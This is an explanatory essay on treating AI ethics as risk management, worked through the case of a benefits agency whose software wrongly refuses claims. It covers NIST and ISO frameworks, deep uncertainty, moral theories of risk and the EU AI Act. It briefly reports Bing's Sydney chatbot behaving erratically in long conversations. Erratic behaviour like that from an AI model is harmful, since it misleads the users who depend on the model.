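# AI ethics as risk management: handling present and future harms under deep uncertainty

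## The steps of risk management and the terms it uses

Risk management is one approach to AI ethics. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems look for the harms they could cause, judge how likely and how bad each harm is, decide what to do about it, and change the decision as they learn more. Engineers, insurers and public health officials worked this way long before AI existed. Supporters of the approach think that people with different moral views can carry it out together, while sceptics think that resolving the hard cases depends on moral theory, meaning a general account of what makes acts or policies right.

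Suppose a public agency pays housing and disability benefits. Software decides most of its 200,000 claims a year, and the agency can spare ten staff for problems connected with AI. They could audit the automated decisions, because some claimants may be losing money the agency owes them. Or they could prepare for much more capable AI, which might file and appeal claims in bulk or forge the evidence behind them. Choices like this are common. Wrong refusals are present harms, meaning harms that come from AI systems now in use or that people expect within a year or two. Bulk claims and forged evidence are later harms, which would come from systems more capable, or far more widely used, than today's.

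### The six steps at the agency

The agency begins by setting the scope: which systems to look at, whose harm counts, how many years ahead to look, and how much risk to bear. These choices may settle the whole matter. If the director sets the scope as "decisions made by systems we operate this year", the preparation work loses its staff before anyone has assessed its value. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term "risk tolerance" for the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. It prescribes no particular level, which has to come from law, sector norms and the organisation's own priorities.

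Next, staff identify hazards. A hazard is a feature of a system or its setting that can lead to harm, and a harm is a bad effect on people or on institutions they depend on. For example, a model trained on last year's eligibility rules is a hazard, and a tenant falling behind on rent because the model rejected a valid claim is a harm. Auditors can find hazards in appeals, complaints and reports of incidents elsewhere. They also need to consider people other than the software's operators, since claimants may never use it themselves. No such records exist for more capable AI, so staff have to rely on tests of new models and guesses about what people would do with them.

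The next step is assessment. A risk is a possible harm, described by how likely and how severe it is, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose the auditors decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims again by hand and find that the software wrongly refused 30. That is 3 per cent, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so the software wrongly refuses between about 4,000 and 8,000 claims a year, with 6,000 as the best guess. A 5 per cent chance of a breakdown that stops 120,000 valid payments also gives a product of 6,000. A manager who sees only the product cannot tell steady errors from a rare breakdown, which is a good reason to report likelihood and severity separately.

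Some risks cannot be measured at all. NIST cautions that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. People easily forget this, because a blank cell in a spreadsheet tends to count as zero when someone adds up the column.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives four options for responding to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The agency could mitigate the risk by having a caseworker check every refusal. It could make the software vendor pay for errors, but this would transfer only the agency's financial loss, and the tenant would still go without. It could avoid the risk by switching the software off. Or it could accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment, and document it for the people who will bear it. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises stopping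 development and deployment safely until someone can manage the risk.

NIST recommends that organisations rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods. The last criterion matters a great deal for the ten members of staff, because auditors have had decades to work out how to sample decisions, while hardly anyone has a tested method for preparing a benefits office for AI that does not exist yet. A manager who applies the criteria literally will therefore lean towards the audit, regardless of which harms are larger.

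The next step is monitoring. The agency can track the share of refusals overturned on appeal, and it can forge payslips with each new generation of models to test whether its checks still catch them. Revision means returning to any earlier step, including setting the scope, when the results show that it needs changing.

### How NIST and ISO arrange the steps

Both of these documents come from NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which sorts the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and the level of risk tolerance. "Map" establishes the context and possible impacts, after which an organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers the response. NIST expects most users to start with mapping once governance is in place, then move back and forth between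 the functions.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a general standard, ISO 31000, for risks of any type. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), consists of principles, a framework and a process. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. This definition is broader than an ethical assessment needs, and it ties risk to the objectives of whoever manages it. An agency whose only objective was to cut costs could count a wrongly refused claim as a gain. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the same process to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system.

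| Step | NIST function | ISO 31000 process |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Govern, map | Scope, context and criteria |
| Identify hazards | Map | Risk identification |
| Assess | Map, measure | Risk analysis and risk evaluation |
| Choose a response | Manage | Risk treatment |
| Monitor | Measure, manage | Monitoring and review |
| Revise | Govern, with a return to any other function | Monitoring and review, with a return to any earlier step |

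NIST and ISO are both revising their texts. Version 1.0 is still the published version of the NIST framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so the next version may list fewer harms. ISO opened a committee ballot on a draft of the next edition of its *Risk management* on 7 January 2026. Vocabulary is also changing in the United States, where a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions stand for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026).

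Neither framework has legal force, unlike the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to tiers of risk. Both leave revision fairly open. The foreword to the 2018 edition of the ISO standard stresses that new knowledge can lead to changes at every stage, and NIST describes its framework as a living document. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares the NIST framework with Chinese, American and European rules and finds that their provisions for change do not specify what information should prompt a change. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But the agency must still decide for itself what would make it move staff from one task to the other.

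The agency also won't find guidance in either text on how to divide ten people. The closest guidance is a draft on technology risk that NIST opened for comment in October 2026. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft promotes describing risks from different fields in the same financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can allocate resources among them. This would work well for comparing wrong refusals with, say, a theft of claimants' data. But the comparison needs an estimate for every risk, and for much more capable AI the agency may have none that its own staff would agree on.

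### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated chances that people can measure, which he called "risk", from chances that they cannot, which he called "uncertainty". A champagne maker faces risk in Knight's sense, because he cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar but knows from experience about how many will, and can treat the loss as a cost of business. Uncertainty applies to cases too unlike one another to yield a frequency, such as whether a new venture will make a profit. Elsewhere in this field, "risk" covers any possible harm, with or without good numbers, so "measurable risk" is a safer term for Knight's narrower sense. The agency's 3 per cent error rate is a measurable risk, at least while the software, the rules and the mix of claimants stay as they were when the auditors drew their sample.

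An accuracy figure can make a risk look measurable when it isn't. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a company that makes hospital records software. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly revealed the answer in the test data. Hospitals that bought the tool had an accuracy figure, but its performance on their own wards was uncertain in Frank Knight's sense, because no one had a record of comparable cases. The benefits agency is in the same position with its vendor's figures until it has audited its own claims.

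Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI governance faces deep uncertainty because neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what side effects they will have. For example, people may disagree about how fast better models would change the agency's work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects to take decades, because firms and offices must first build applications and then reorganise around them. They note that electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Kolt and colleagues emphasise abilities that appear suddenly and failures that spread from one connected system to the next. People who hold these two views could agree on every test result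 and still advise the agency differently, because they disagree about how a model's abilities lead to its effects.

Ignorance means not knowing all the possible outcomes. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began to behave erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns, so this failure was not on any list of risks and nobody could have assigned it a probability. This kind of ignorance depends on who draws up the list, and a more patient tester might have found the fault. But no list will be complete, so NIST also asks organisations to have procedures for responding to and recovering from previously unknown risks.

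It also matters whether more evidence could remove the uncertainty. In December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and by mid-February 2025 NASA put its chance of striking the Earth in December 2032 at about 3 per cent. Within days, further observations narrowed down the orbit and the figure fell almost to zero. The asteroid had been on one course all along, and the percentage reflected what astronomers did not yet know about it. Analysts can study past crises to improve their estimates of the chance of a nuclear war in 2032 somewhat, but no observation made today could settle the question, because the answer depends on orders that leaders have not given and accidents that have not happened. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that evidence could remove and "aleatory" for uncertainty about how events will unfold.

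A larger audit would reduce the uncertainty about the agency's true rate of wrong refusals, which makes it similar to the uncertainty about the asteroid's orbit. The arrival of much more capable AI depends partly on technical facts that researchers could discover sooner with more funding, so Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case for making the reduction of uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. But it also depends on what companies, investors and governments choose to do, and research can reduce that uncertainty only a little. An agency that puts off all preparation until it has the evidence assumes, perhaps without noticing, that research can resolve the uncertainty.

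### Predictive horizon and timeline

A predictive horizon is how far ahead a given kind of forecast is reliable enough to guide a decision. The agency can probably forecast next year's claims quite well from past caseloads and the state of the economy. Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do have sometimes failed much sooner. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, appeared in November 2024, existing models could solve 2 per cent of it. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Within two months, OpenAI's o3 model had solved over 25 per cent, as Kolt and colleagues recount. One missed forecast does not set the horizon for every question about AI, but this one failed well within the agency's annual budget cycle.

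Horizons also depend on how much detail a forecast needs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their own exercise to thinking ahead at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to consider what an industrial world might be like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Similarly, the agency may be able to foresee that forged evidence will get cheaper to produce long before it can foresee which tools people will use to produce it.

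A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The stated level matters as much as the date. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such exam scores can't even be used to predict whether AI will replace professional workers. A more useful milestone for the agency might be software that can prepare a convincing false claim, and argue the appeal, without human help. A forecaster can pick any year, but whether the agency should rely on the timeline depends on the predictive horizon for forecasts of that kind. For transformative AI, meaning AI that changes nearly every sector of society quickly and radically, forecasts range from the next few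 years to several decades away.

The agency could follow every step correctly and still face three questions. Is this method enough for ethics, or does someone involved also need a moral theory, at least to say what counts as a harm and how much each person's harm counts? How should the agency compare a tenant's loss of this month's rent with a much larger harm that may come years from now or never? And what should it do, and what decision rule should it use, when nobody knows how soon much more capable AI will arrive?

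## Deciding what risk management can settle and what needs moral theory

### Agreement without a shared theory

People can agree about a harm and its remedy even when their reasons differ, and the case for risk management rests largely on such agreements. One caseworker at the benefits agency may be a utilitarian, who judges policies by the total well-being they produce, while another puts individual rights first. Both can see that a tenant with a valid claim should get her money, and both would probably sign an instruction to check refusals by hand.

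Committees have reached agreement before without sharing a moral theory. In the mid-1970s, a commission of eleven people advised the US government on protecting the subjects of medical research. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, recalled in *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981) that the members mostly agreed about particular kinds of case but disagreed when they explained why. They could draw on a record of known abuses, but nobody has such a record for AI much more capable than today's. Toulmin's experience is therefore better evidence about present harms, such as wrong refusals, than about later ones.

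Other people can also check the steps. An outside auditor can draw a fresh sample of claims and see whether the error rate is still near 3 per cent, whereas a promise to use AI fairly gives her nothing to measure. By April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, had collected over 160 sets of AI principles containing such promises. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) describes these documents as light on operational guidance. Researchers at Harvard found eight themes in 35 of the most significant sets, including privacy and non-discrimination. These two can conflict at the agency. To find out whether the software refuses disabled claimants more often, staff must record who is disabled, but the privacy principle discourages collecting more data than they need. The principles alone don't tell a director how to resolve this conflict. If she assesses the risks, she at least has to estimate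 how many wrong refusals the data would uncover and how likely a leak is, although she must still decide how a leaked diagnosis compares with a lost month's rent.

Risk management can be just as vague. Nearly a third of the documents Budish reviewed centre on risk, but he judged that none adequately explained how to define and measure it under uncertainty. He distinguishes people who want to calculate risks from people who want affected groups to settle them through social and political discussion, and he favours discussion for AI. The two groups use the same words for different tasks, so a claim that risk management can settle a question may be true of only one approach.

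### Rival worries on one chart

The dispute over AI risk in 2023 shows what supporters of the risk-management approach hope to gain. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings were speculative, drew attention away from discrimination and other present harms, and helped companies avoid regulation.

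Some defenders of established risk analysis proposed making this argument more productive by having both sides place their worries on one matrix of likelihood and severity. Runaway AI might be rated unlikely but very severe, and biased decisions nearly certain but less severe. Organisations would then respond to each risk in proportion to its size. A chemicals company already works like this when it guards against spills this year while planning for a time when its carbon-heavy business is no longer profitable. An organisation could also acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now, and others could then dispute that position.

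The proposal separates the question of how large a risk is from the question of what political effects follow from talking about it, which the dispute had conflated. Someone who thinks extinction warnings crowd out other concerns can present this as a claim about scarce attention, and her opponents can look for evidence. But some critics believe that the people issuing the warnings have a sinister agenda, and these critics are unlikely to work with them on a risk matrix. Rating severity also requires moral judgement. How much worse extinction would be than a disaster that killed half of humanity depends partly on how much the lives of future people count, and longtermists and their critics disagree about that.

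### Fewer errors, but not for everyone

People can agree on the numbers and still disagree morally. Suppose the vendor offers the agency a new version of its software. The current version wrongly refuses 3 per cent of claims in every group. The new version compares claims with employers' payroll records, which makes it more accurate for people on steady pay and less accurate for people whose earnings change from week to week.

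| Claimants | Claims a year | Wrong refusals, current version | Wrong refusals, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 20,000 | 600 (3%) | 2,200 (11%) |
| Everyone else | 180,000 | 5,400 (3%) | 1,800 (1%) |
| All | 200,000 | 6,000 (3%) | 4,000 (2%) |

The new version would cut wrong refusals by a third and nearly quadruple the rate among people with irregular earnings. Whether the agency should install it depends on moral choices that its staff have made at every step, often without noticing:

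- **Scope.** The analysts counted claimants and left out their children, who also go short when a claim fails.
- **Hazards and harms.** They listed lost money as a harm. They did not list the humiliation of having to prove one's honesty, which a claimant may feel even if the agency pays her in full later.
- **Assessment.** By adding up wrong refusals across the caseload, they assumed that a gain to one claimant can make up for a loss to another.
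- **Response.** They took it that people who apply accept the chance of an error. A claimant who needs the money can't take her claim to a competitor, so her application shows very little about consent. Someone also had to choose the level of error that the agency would accept.
- **Monitoring and revision.** They decided how much evidence of a problem would be enough to reopen the decision.

In *Risk assessment*, Shrader-Frechette (1998) also includes discounting future losses among choices of this kind, because it bears on the rights of later generations.

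The standard of evidence is perhaps the easiest of these choices to mistake for a technical matter. Suppose the auditors test the new version on 50 valid claims from people with irregular earnings, and it wrongly refuses four. If the true rate were still 3 per cent, they would see four or more wrong refusals about 6 per cent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 per cent cut-off for statistical significance. An auditor who follows scientific convention would report that she has not shown a problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains that this convention guards against false alarms, which matter most within science, but gives little protection against missing a real effect. When an aircraft engine is suspected of having a fault, almost everyone would rather delay a sound aircraft than fly a defective one. The agency has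 to decide which mistake is worse for it to make, and it cannot do that with statistics alone.

### Hansson on imposing risk

A manager who compares total benefits with total risks would install the new version. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects that this method disregards persons. He describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole exceed the health risks it creates. The neighbours carry all of the health risk and receive a small share of the money, but the totals don't reflect this. Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which stands unless something outweighs it. To justify a risk to "Ms Smith", the decision-maker must give reasons why she in particular should bear it.

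No society could treat this right as absolute, since anyone who drives through a town slightly endangers its residents. Hansson argues from reciprocity that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Residents accept one another's driving, for example, because each of them gets to drive. The new software fails this test as it stands, because it makes fewer errors for people with steady pay and more for people with irregular earnings, who get nothing in return.

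In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) asks analysts to sort the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then to look for troubling combinations of these roles. At the agency, the director decides and benefits from a lower headline error rate. A delivery driver with irregular shifts is exposed to the risk but neither decides nor benefits. An analyst can draw up this list in an afternoon without settling any question of moral theory, but she needs some moral view to find the combination troubling.

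Hansson's encyclopedia entry argues that each of the main candidates for a complete moral theory has trouble with risk. Utilitarians usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If they must expose either one person to a 90 per cent chance of death or a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each, they have to choose the one person, because that means 0.9 expected deaths instead of one. Many people find that unfair. Rights theorists have to answer Robert Nozick's question of how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm would itself violate someone's rights. A probability limit looks arbitrary in a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation. According to Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond sketches.

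Contract theorists ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, and two of the best known, John Harsanyi and John Rawls, would disagree about the software. Harsanyi assumed that people in this position know the odds. They would accept the new version because, with a one in ten chance of irregular earnings, it would lower their overall chance of a wrong refusal from 3 to 2 per cent. Rawls assumed that they do not know the odds and therefore make the worst position as good as possible. They would reject the new version because the worst-placed claimant faces an 11 per cent error rate under it, compared with 3 per cent under the old one. Hansson doubts that such thought experiments help much with real risks, and the delivery driver does know that his shifts are irregular. But the example shows that sceptics of risk management cannot end an argument simply by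 calling for moral theory, because moral theories can disagree.

The agency can sometimes avoid the moral conflict by finding another option. Suppose the new version refuses 5,000 of the 20,000 claims from people with irregular earnings, and caseworkers check each of these refusals by hand and catch three quarters of the mistakes. That leaves 550 wrong refusals, or 2.75 per cent of the group's claims, which is below the current rate. Everyone else keeps the 1 per cent rate. A utilitarian, a Rawlsian and Hansson could all prefer this to the current software. At half an hour per refusal, the checks would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. If the agency can't spare that much staff time, it still has to resolve the moral conflict.

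### Wrongs without harms

A harm count also misses people whom the agency treats badly without hurting them. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) define an ethical risk of an AI system as the possibility that someone connected with it will fail in an ethical responsibility towards someone else. They distinguish harms from wrongs. A reckless driver who hits nobody, for example, has done wrong without causing harm. Suppose the director installs the new version without looking at the figures for each group, and by luck every wrongly refused claimant wins on appeal before the rent is due. The agency's register of harms would be almost empty, but she would still have failed the people who depended on her.

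Douglas and colleagues connect this with domination, an idea from republican political theory. One person dominates another when she can make decisions that affect him and he has no say in them. Claimants depend on the director and the vendor in this way, much as pedestrians depend on a company that runs driverless taxis. Douglas and colleagues think this dependence need not become domination if the decision-makers meet their responsibilities, which include explaining their decisions and answering for the results. An assessor can therefore check whether, when the vendor cannot explain why its software refused a claim, someone at the agency can justify the refusal on other grounds. If no one can, the agency should not let the refusal stand.

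However, the definition doesn't specify what people's responsibilities are, and an assessor needs to know this before she can look for failures. Job descriptions, professional codes and the law will supply many of these responsibilities, but where they don't, she faces questions on which moral theorists disagree.

### Rights and the risk tiers of the EU AI Act

This problem is most serious when it concerns rights, and the EU's AI Act is the obvious case to examine. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It bans some practices outright and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that covers access to essential services, including public benefits. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have transparency duties, and the rest have few duties or none. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, by their capabilities, according to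 the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Someone who takes rights seriously may object to treating them as risks to be managed. If a claimant has a right to a fair decision, an official can't make an unfair one acceptable by showing that such decisions are rare or have mild effects. Under the 2021 proposal, which Budish describes, the European Commission could add a system to the high-risk list if it threatened rights or safety at least as much as systems already on the list. The Commission would consider, among other things, how many people the system might affect and whether they could reverse the result. Numbers are a sensible way to decide where inspectors should go first, but they have no bearing on whether the agency has wronged this claimant.

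The Act's timetable raises the same difficulty. In July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation (summarised by the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) that delays the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as public benefits, until 2 December 2027 (according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator). If lawmakers should balance the burden of these duties against the benefits of AI, the delay may be reasonable. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and has only postponed the problem. But if a claimant has a right to a safeguard, it would be hard to explain to her why it has to wait until companies are ready.

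Defenders of the tiers have good replies. The outright bans do not involve case-by-case weighing. Since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and no company can justify such a use by its benefits. EU data protection and equality law still apply, so the tiers are not a claimant's only protection. People who want to protect rights also need risk assessment. The agency would not have known about the 11 per cent error rate if nobody had tested the software on separate groups.

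These replies support a division of labour in which rights set limits and officials weigh risks within them. This works well where the limit is clear, but here it is not. Discrimination law does not usually protect people on the basis of irregular earnings, and the director cannot tell from the high-risk status of benefits software whether 11 per cent is too much for this group. She could ask whether the group contains more women or more members of an ethnic minority, in which case equality law might apply. If it doesn't apply, she has to make the moral judgement herself.

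### When the decision-maker doubts every theory

By this point the director may be unsure which moral theory to believe. Some philosophers would have her treat this like any other uncertainty and maximise expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. She gives each theory a credence, which is her degree of belief in it as a number between 0 and 1. She then scores every option as a believer in each theory would, multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results for each option. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2025) examines and rejects this procedure in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*.

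Van de Poel illustrates the procedure with a government considering a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The scores are invented, and the credences are in brackets.

| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

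A full lockdown wins, but this result assumes that a point means the same in every column. Doubling all three libertarian scores would preserve their order and proportions, yet "no lockdown" would rise to 38 and win. Supporters of the procedure suggest that moral reality may contain a universal scale, but van de Poel points out that even if it did, nobody would know which numbers to write in the table. One alternative is to use only the rankings, with three points for each theory's top option, two for the next and one for the last. A partial lockdown then wins, although this method still assumes that a place in one theory's ranking is worth as much as the same place in another's.

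His other objection is that the calculation doesn't give citizens a good reason for having to stay at home. A delivery driver who can't pay his rent as a result can expect to hear why, and "the calculation came out at 31" is a poor answer. Pointing to the procedure, as a government does when it defends an election result, would be less convincing here, because an election gets its authority from the voters, while this calculation uses one decision-maker's beliefs.

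Using other rules does not fix the approach. A decision-maker who follows the theory she believes most would choose a full lockdown. Under maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, she would choose no lockdown, because of a libertarian theory in which she has a credence of only 0.2. Each of the three options comes out best under at least one of the procedures that van de Poel tries on this example.

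He concludes that moral theories often complement one another, and that a decision-maker should draw on several of them from the start and look for a policy that fits them together. Uncertainty about morality can itself be a reason to choose a reversible option. He also recommends Hansson's technique of hypothetical retrospection, in which people imagine how a decision could turn out and ask whether they could still defend it. The director might imagine an eviction after the new software wrongly refused a claim, when she had known about the 11 per cent. She might also imagine an eviction under the old software, when she had turned down a version that would have got that claim right. Both decisions would be hard to defend, which is a reason to try the new version with hand checks and a review date.

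This advice is sensible but less definite than a formula. Two conscientious directors could deliberate this way and reach different decisions, and an auditor could check only that each had given her reasons. Van de Poel does not claim to have worked out a full alternative. For a public body, though, a decision with reasons people can dispute is probably better than a precise number nobody can explain.

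### Who gets to describe the risk

So far the director has been choosing between two versions of the software. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff would ask why she is choosing between those two. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), he argues that researchers who detect bias and measure fairness often do free repair work for the industry, and that corporate ethics guidelines distract people from asking whether they want the technology at all. He wants them to ask who gains power from it and whose voice goes unheard. On this view, a careful audit might do the agency's claimants a disservice, because it would make the use of automated decisions about disability seem settled, apart from a few faults to correct.

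Risk managers can reply that their method includes avoiding a risk altogether, and NIST advises stopping development and deployment in severe cases. That reply is fair in principle, but in practice it depends on who sets the scope, and a director who signed the contract for the software is in a poor position to consider going without it. The agency could answer much of Mühlhoff's objection by having someone outside the department decide whether automation is an option. That person would still need a view about which decisions a public body should leave to people.

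A related complaint is that experts ignore what other people know. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the British government restricted the sale of sheep from the hills of Cumbria, and its scientists expected the restrictions to last three weeks. They had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but in the peaty soil of the hills the grass could keep absorbing it, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had also overlooked local knowledge about how sheep graze and how they fare when penned for an experiment. The farmers knew facts that belonged in the assessment, whether or not they shared the scientists' values.

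Hansson argues more generally that, for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk. He would have experts investigate the facts and options and leave decisions to the political process. Claimants with irregular earnings could have told the agency that employers often file payroll records late, and asking them before the trial would have taken little effort. This is a reason to involve more people in risk management, along the lines Budish recommends. The agency would still have reason to measure errors, since claimants' reports of them would be easier to dismiss without an audit to confirm them.

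### Whether great changes need larger theories

Noriega and Casanovas, in *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, draw the line between risk management and ethics differently. They would handle most AI risk with conventional methods and common sense, and turn to ethics mainly for the risks that come from the autonomy of AI systems. The benefits case suggests that this division is too simple, because the software does nothing unexpected or especially autonomous, yet the hard moral question arises from an ordinary table of error rates.

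The philosopher Seth Lazar looks much further ahead in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He points out that existing moral and political theories assume that persons are roughly equal in their abilities, vulnerable to one another and dependent on one another. Transformative AI could undermine all three assumptions. It might greatly alter what some humans can do, or include artificial agents that meet the usual criteria for being persons and can copy, merge or divide themselves. When the agency adds up wrong refusals, it can count each person once without defending that choice, but it would have to defend it if a claimant could make a thousand copies of itself.

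Political philosophers have spent decades avoiding grand, unified visions of society, but Lazar suggests that "an age of genuine revolutions may demand greater ambition". He says philosophers could criticise the futures that AI companies say they are building, show where present theories would fail, or try to build a new theory for a transformed world. He calls the last especially hard, because the properties of transformative AI are difficult to predict and it would affect every part of society. But because its effects would be so broad, he thinks it would be riskier still to imagine AI changing while most of society stays the same. All three approaches make sense only if transformative AI lies within the technological horizon, his term for the range of futures people can understand from what they know now. Lazar thinks it does, but accepts that reasonable experts disagree. A risk manager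 could fairly object that the agency has to decide about its software this year, and that a theory written now for a transformed world may turn out to be useless.

Lazar would keep the search for particular hazards, which he recommends for nearer-term AI, but his best argument for going beyond it concerns democracy. A company might build a superintelligent system that is safe and does what people ask, and people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer govern themselves. Each handover could pass a risk assessment, because each might leave everyone better off. An assessor would catch the loss only if someone had listed self-government among the things to protect, and she would need a political theory to decide how much convenience to give up for it.

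## Sorting harms by how far ahead they can be foreseen

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" sort badly

An assessor with a long list of harms has to sort them before she can estimate them. Dividing them into near-term and long-term is difficult because the same harm can begin soon and last for decades. A wrong refusal of benefits, which many people would call a near-term harm, could affect a family for decades if it leads to an eviction. A gradual loss of self-government, which many would call a long-term harm, may already have begun if officials accept software decisions that they can't explain.

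Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that researchers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently. One guide to working in AI policy called issues near-term if society was already dealing with them, and long-term if they arose only or mainly with much more advanced AI. Because it defined the first label by date and the second by technology, the slow effects of today's software do not clearly fit either.

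Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions, each of which is a spectrum. "Capabilities" is how advanced the AI has to be, "impacts" is how far into the future its effects reach, "certainty" is how well people understand the harm and how sure of it they are, and "extremity" is the harm's scale. They use these dimensions to describe researchers' priorities, but an assessor can also apply them to single harms.

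The same harm often falls at different points on these scales. Suppose the agency's software overestimates some claimants' earnings and bills them for debts they don't owe. The software is simple and an auditor can confirm the error, but the resulting bad credit record could keep a family out of decent housing for years. Forging a whole claim and arguing the appeal would require more advanced AI, but the effects might be brief if the agency soon found a better way to check earnings.

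Confusing the scales also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it now.

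Sorting harms into near-term and long-term also leaves out the middle. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. It bases this on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and hard to change once they are obvious. In the middle period, biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies might combine to lock in inequality, even if each looked manageable alone. The weakness of this proposal is that it depends on how fast AI advances, and if progress is faster than predicted, a harm expected in ten years may arrive in two.

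### Lazar's technological horizon

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar defines the technological horizon by which futures people can understand from what they know about today's AI systems and institutions, rather than by date. Imagining a different society as well as different AI means inventing a whole world. When people imagine purely hypothetical AI, they have almost nothing to constrain their guesses, and they can't influence its design except by stopping AI research altogether.

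The technological horizon differs from the predictive horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays reliable. The agency may have no idea when claimants will start using AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision, but it can work out what those agents would do to its appeals office. That harm is beyond the agency's predictive horizon but within the technological one.

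Lazar asks which features of a plausible system would make good or bad outcomes more likely in the world as it is, without trying to predict the whole outcome. He takes no position on whether agents will stall for years, match a competent computer user or far surpass one. But he observes that agents would greatly extend what their owners can do, and that a few large platform companies already have considerable power over their users. Agents would therefore tend to concentrate power further, though other forces might offset this.

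The agency can do the same with one feature of agents: they let people appeal with almost no effort. Suppose it refuses 35,000 claims a year and 5,000 of those claimants appeal. If half of the other 30,000 also appealed because an agent did the paperwork, the office would have 20,000 appeals to hear, four times as many as now. Some would come from tenants the software had wrongly refused, who would otherwise have given up. Lazar wants analysts to look for such opportunities as well as hazards.

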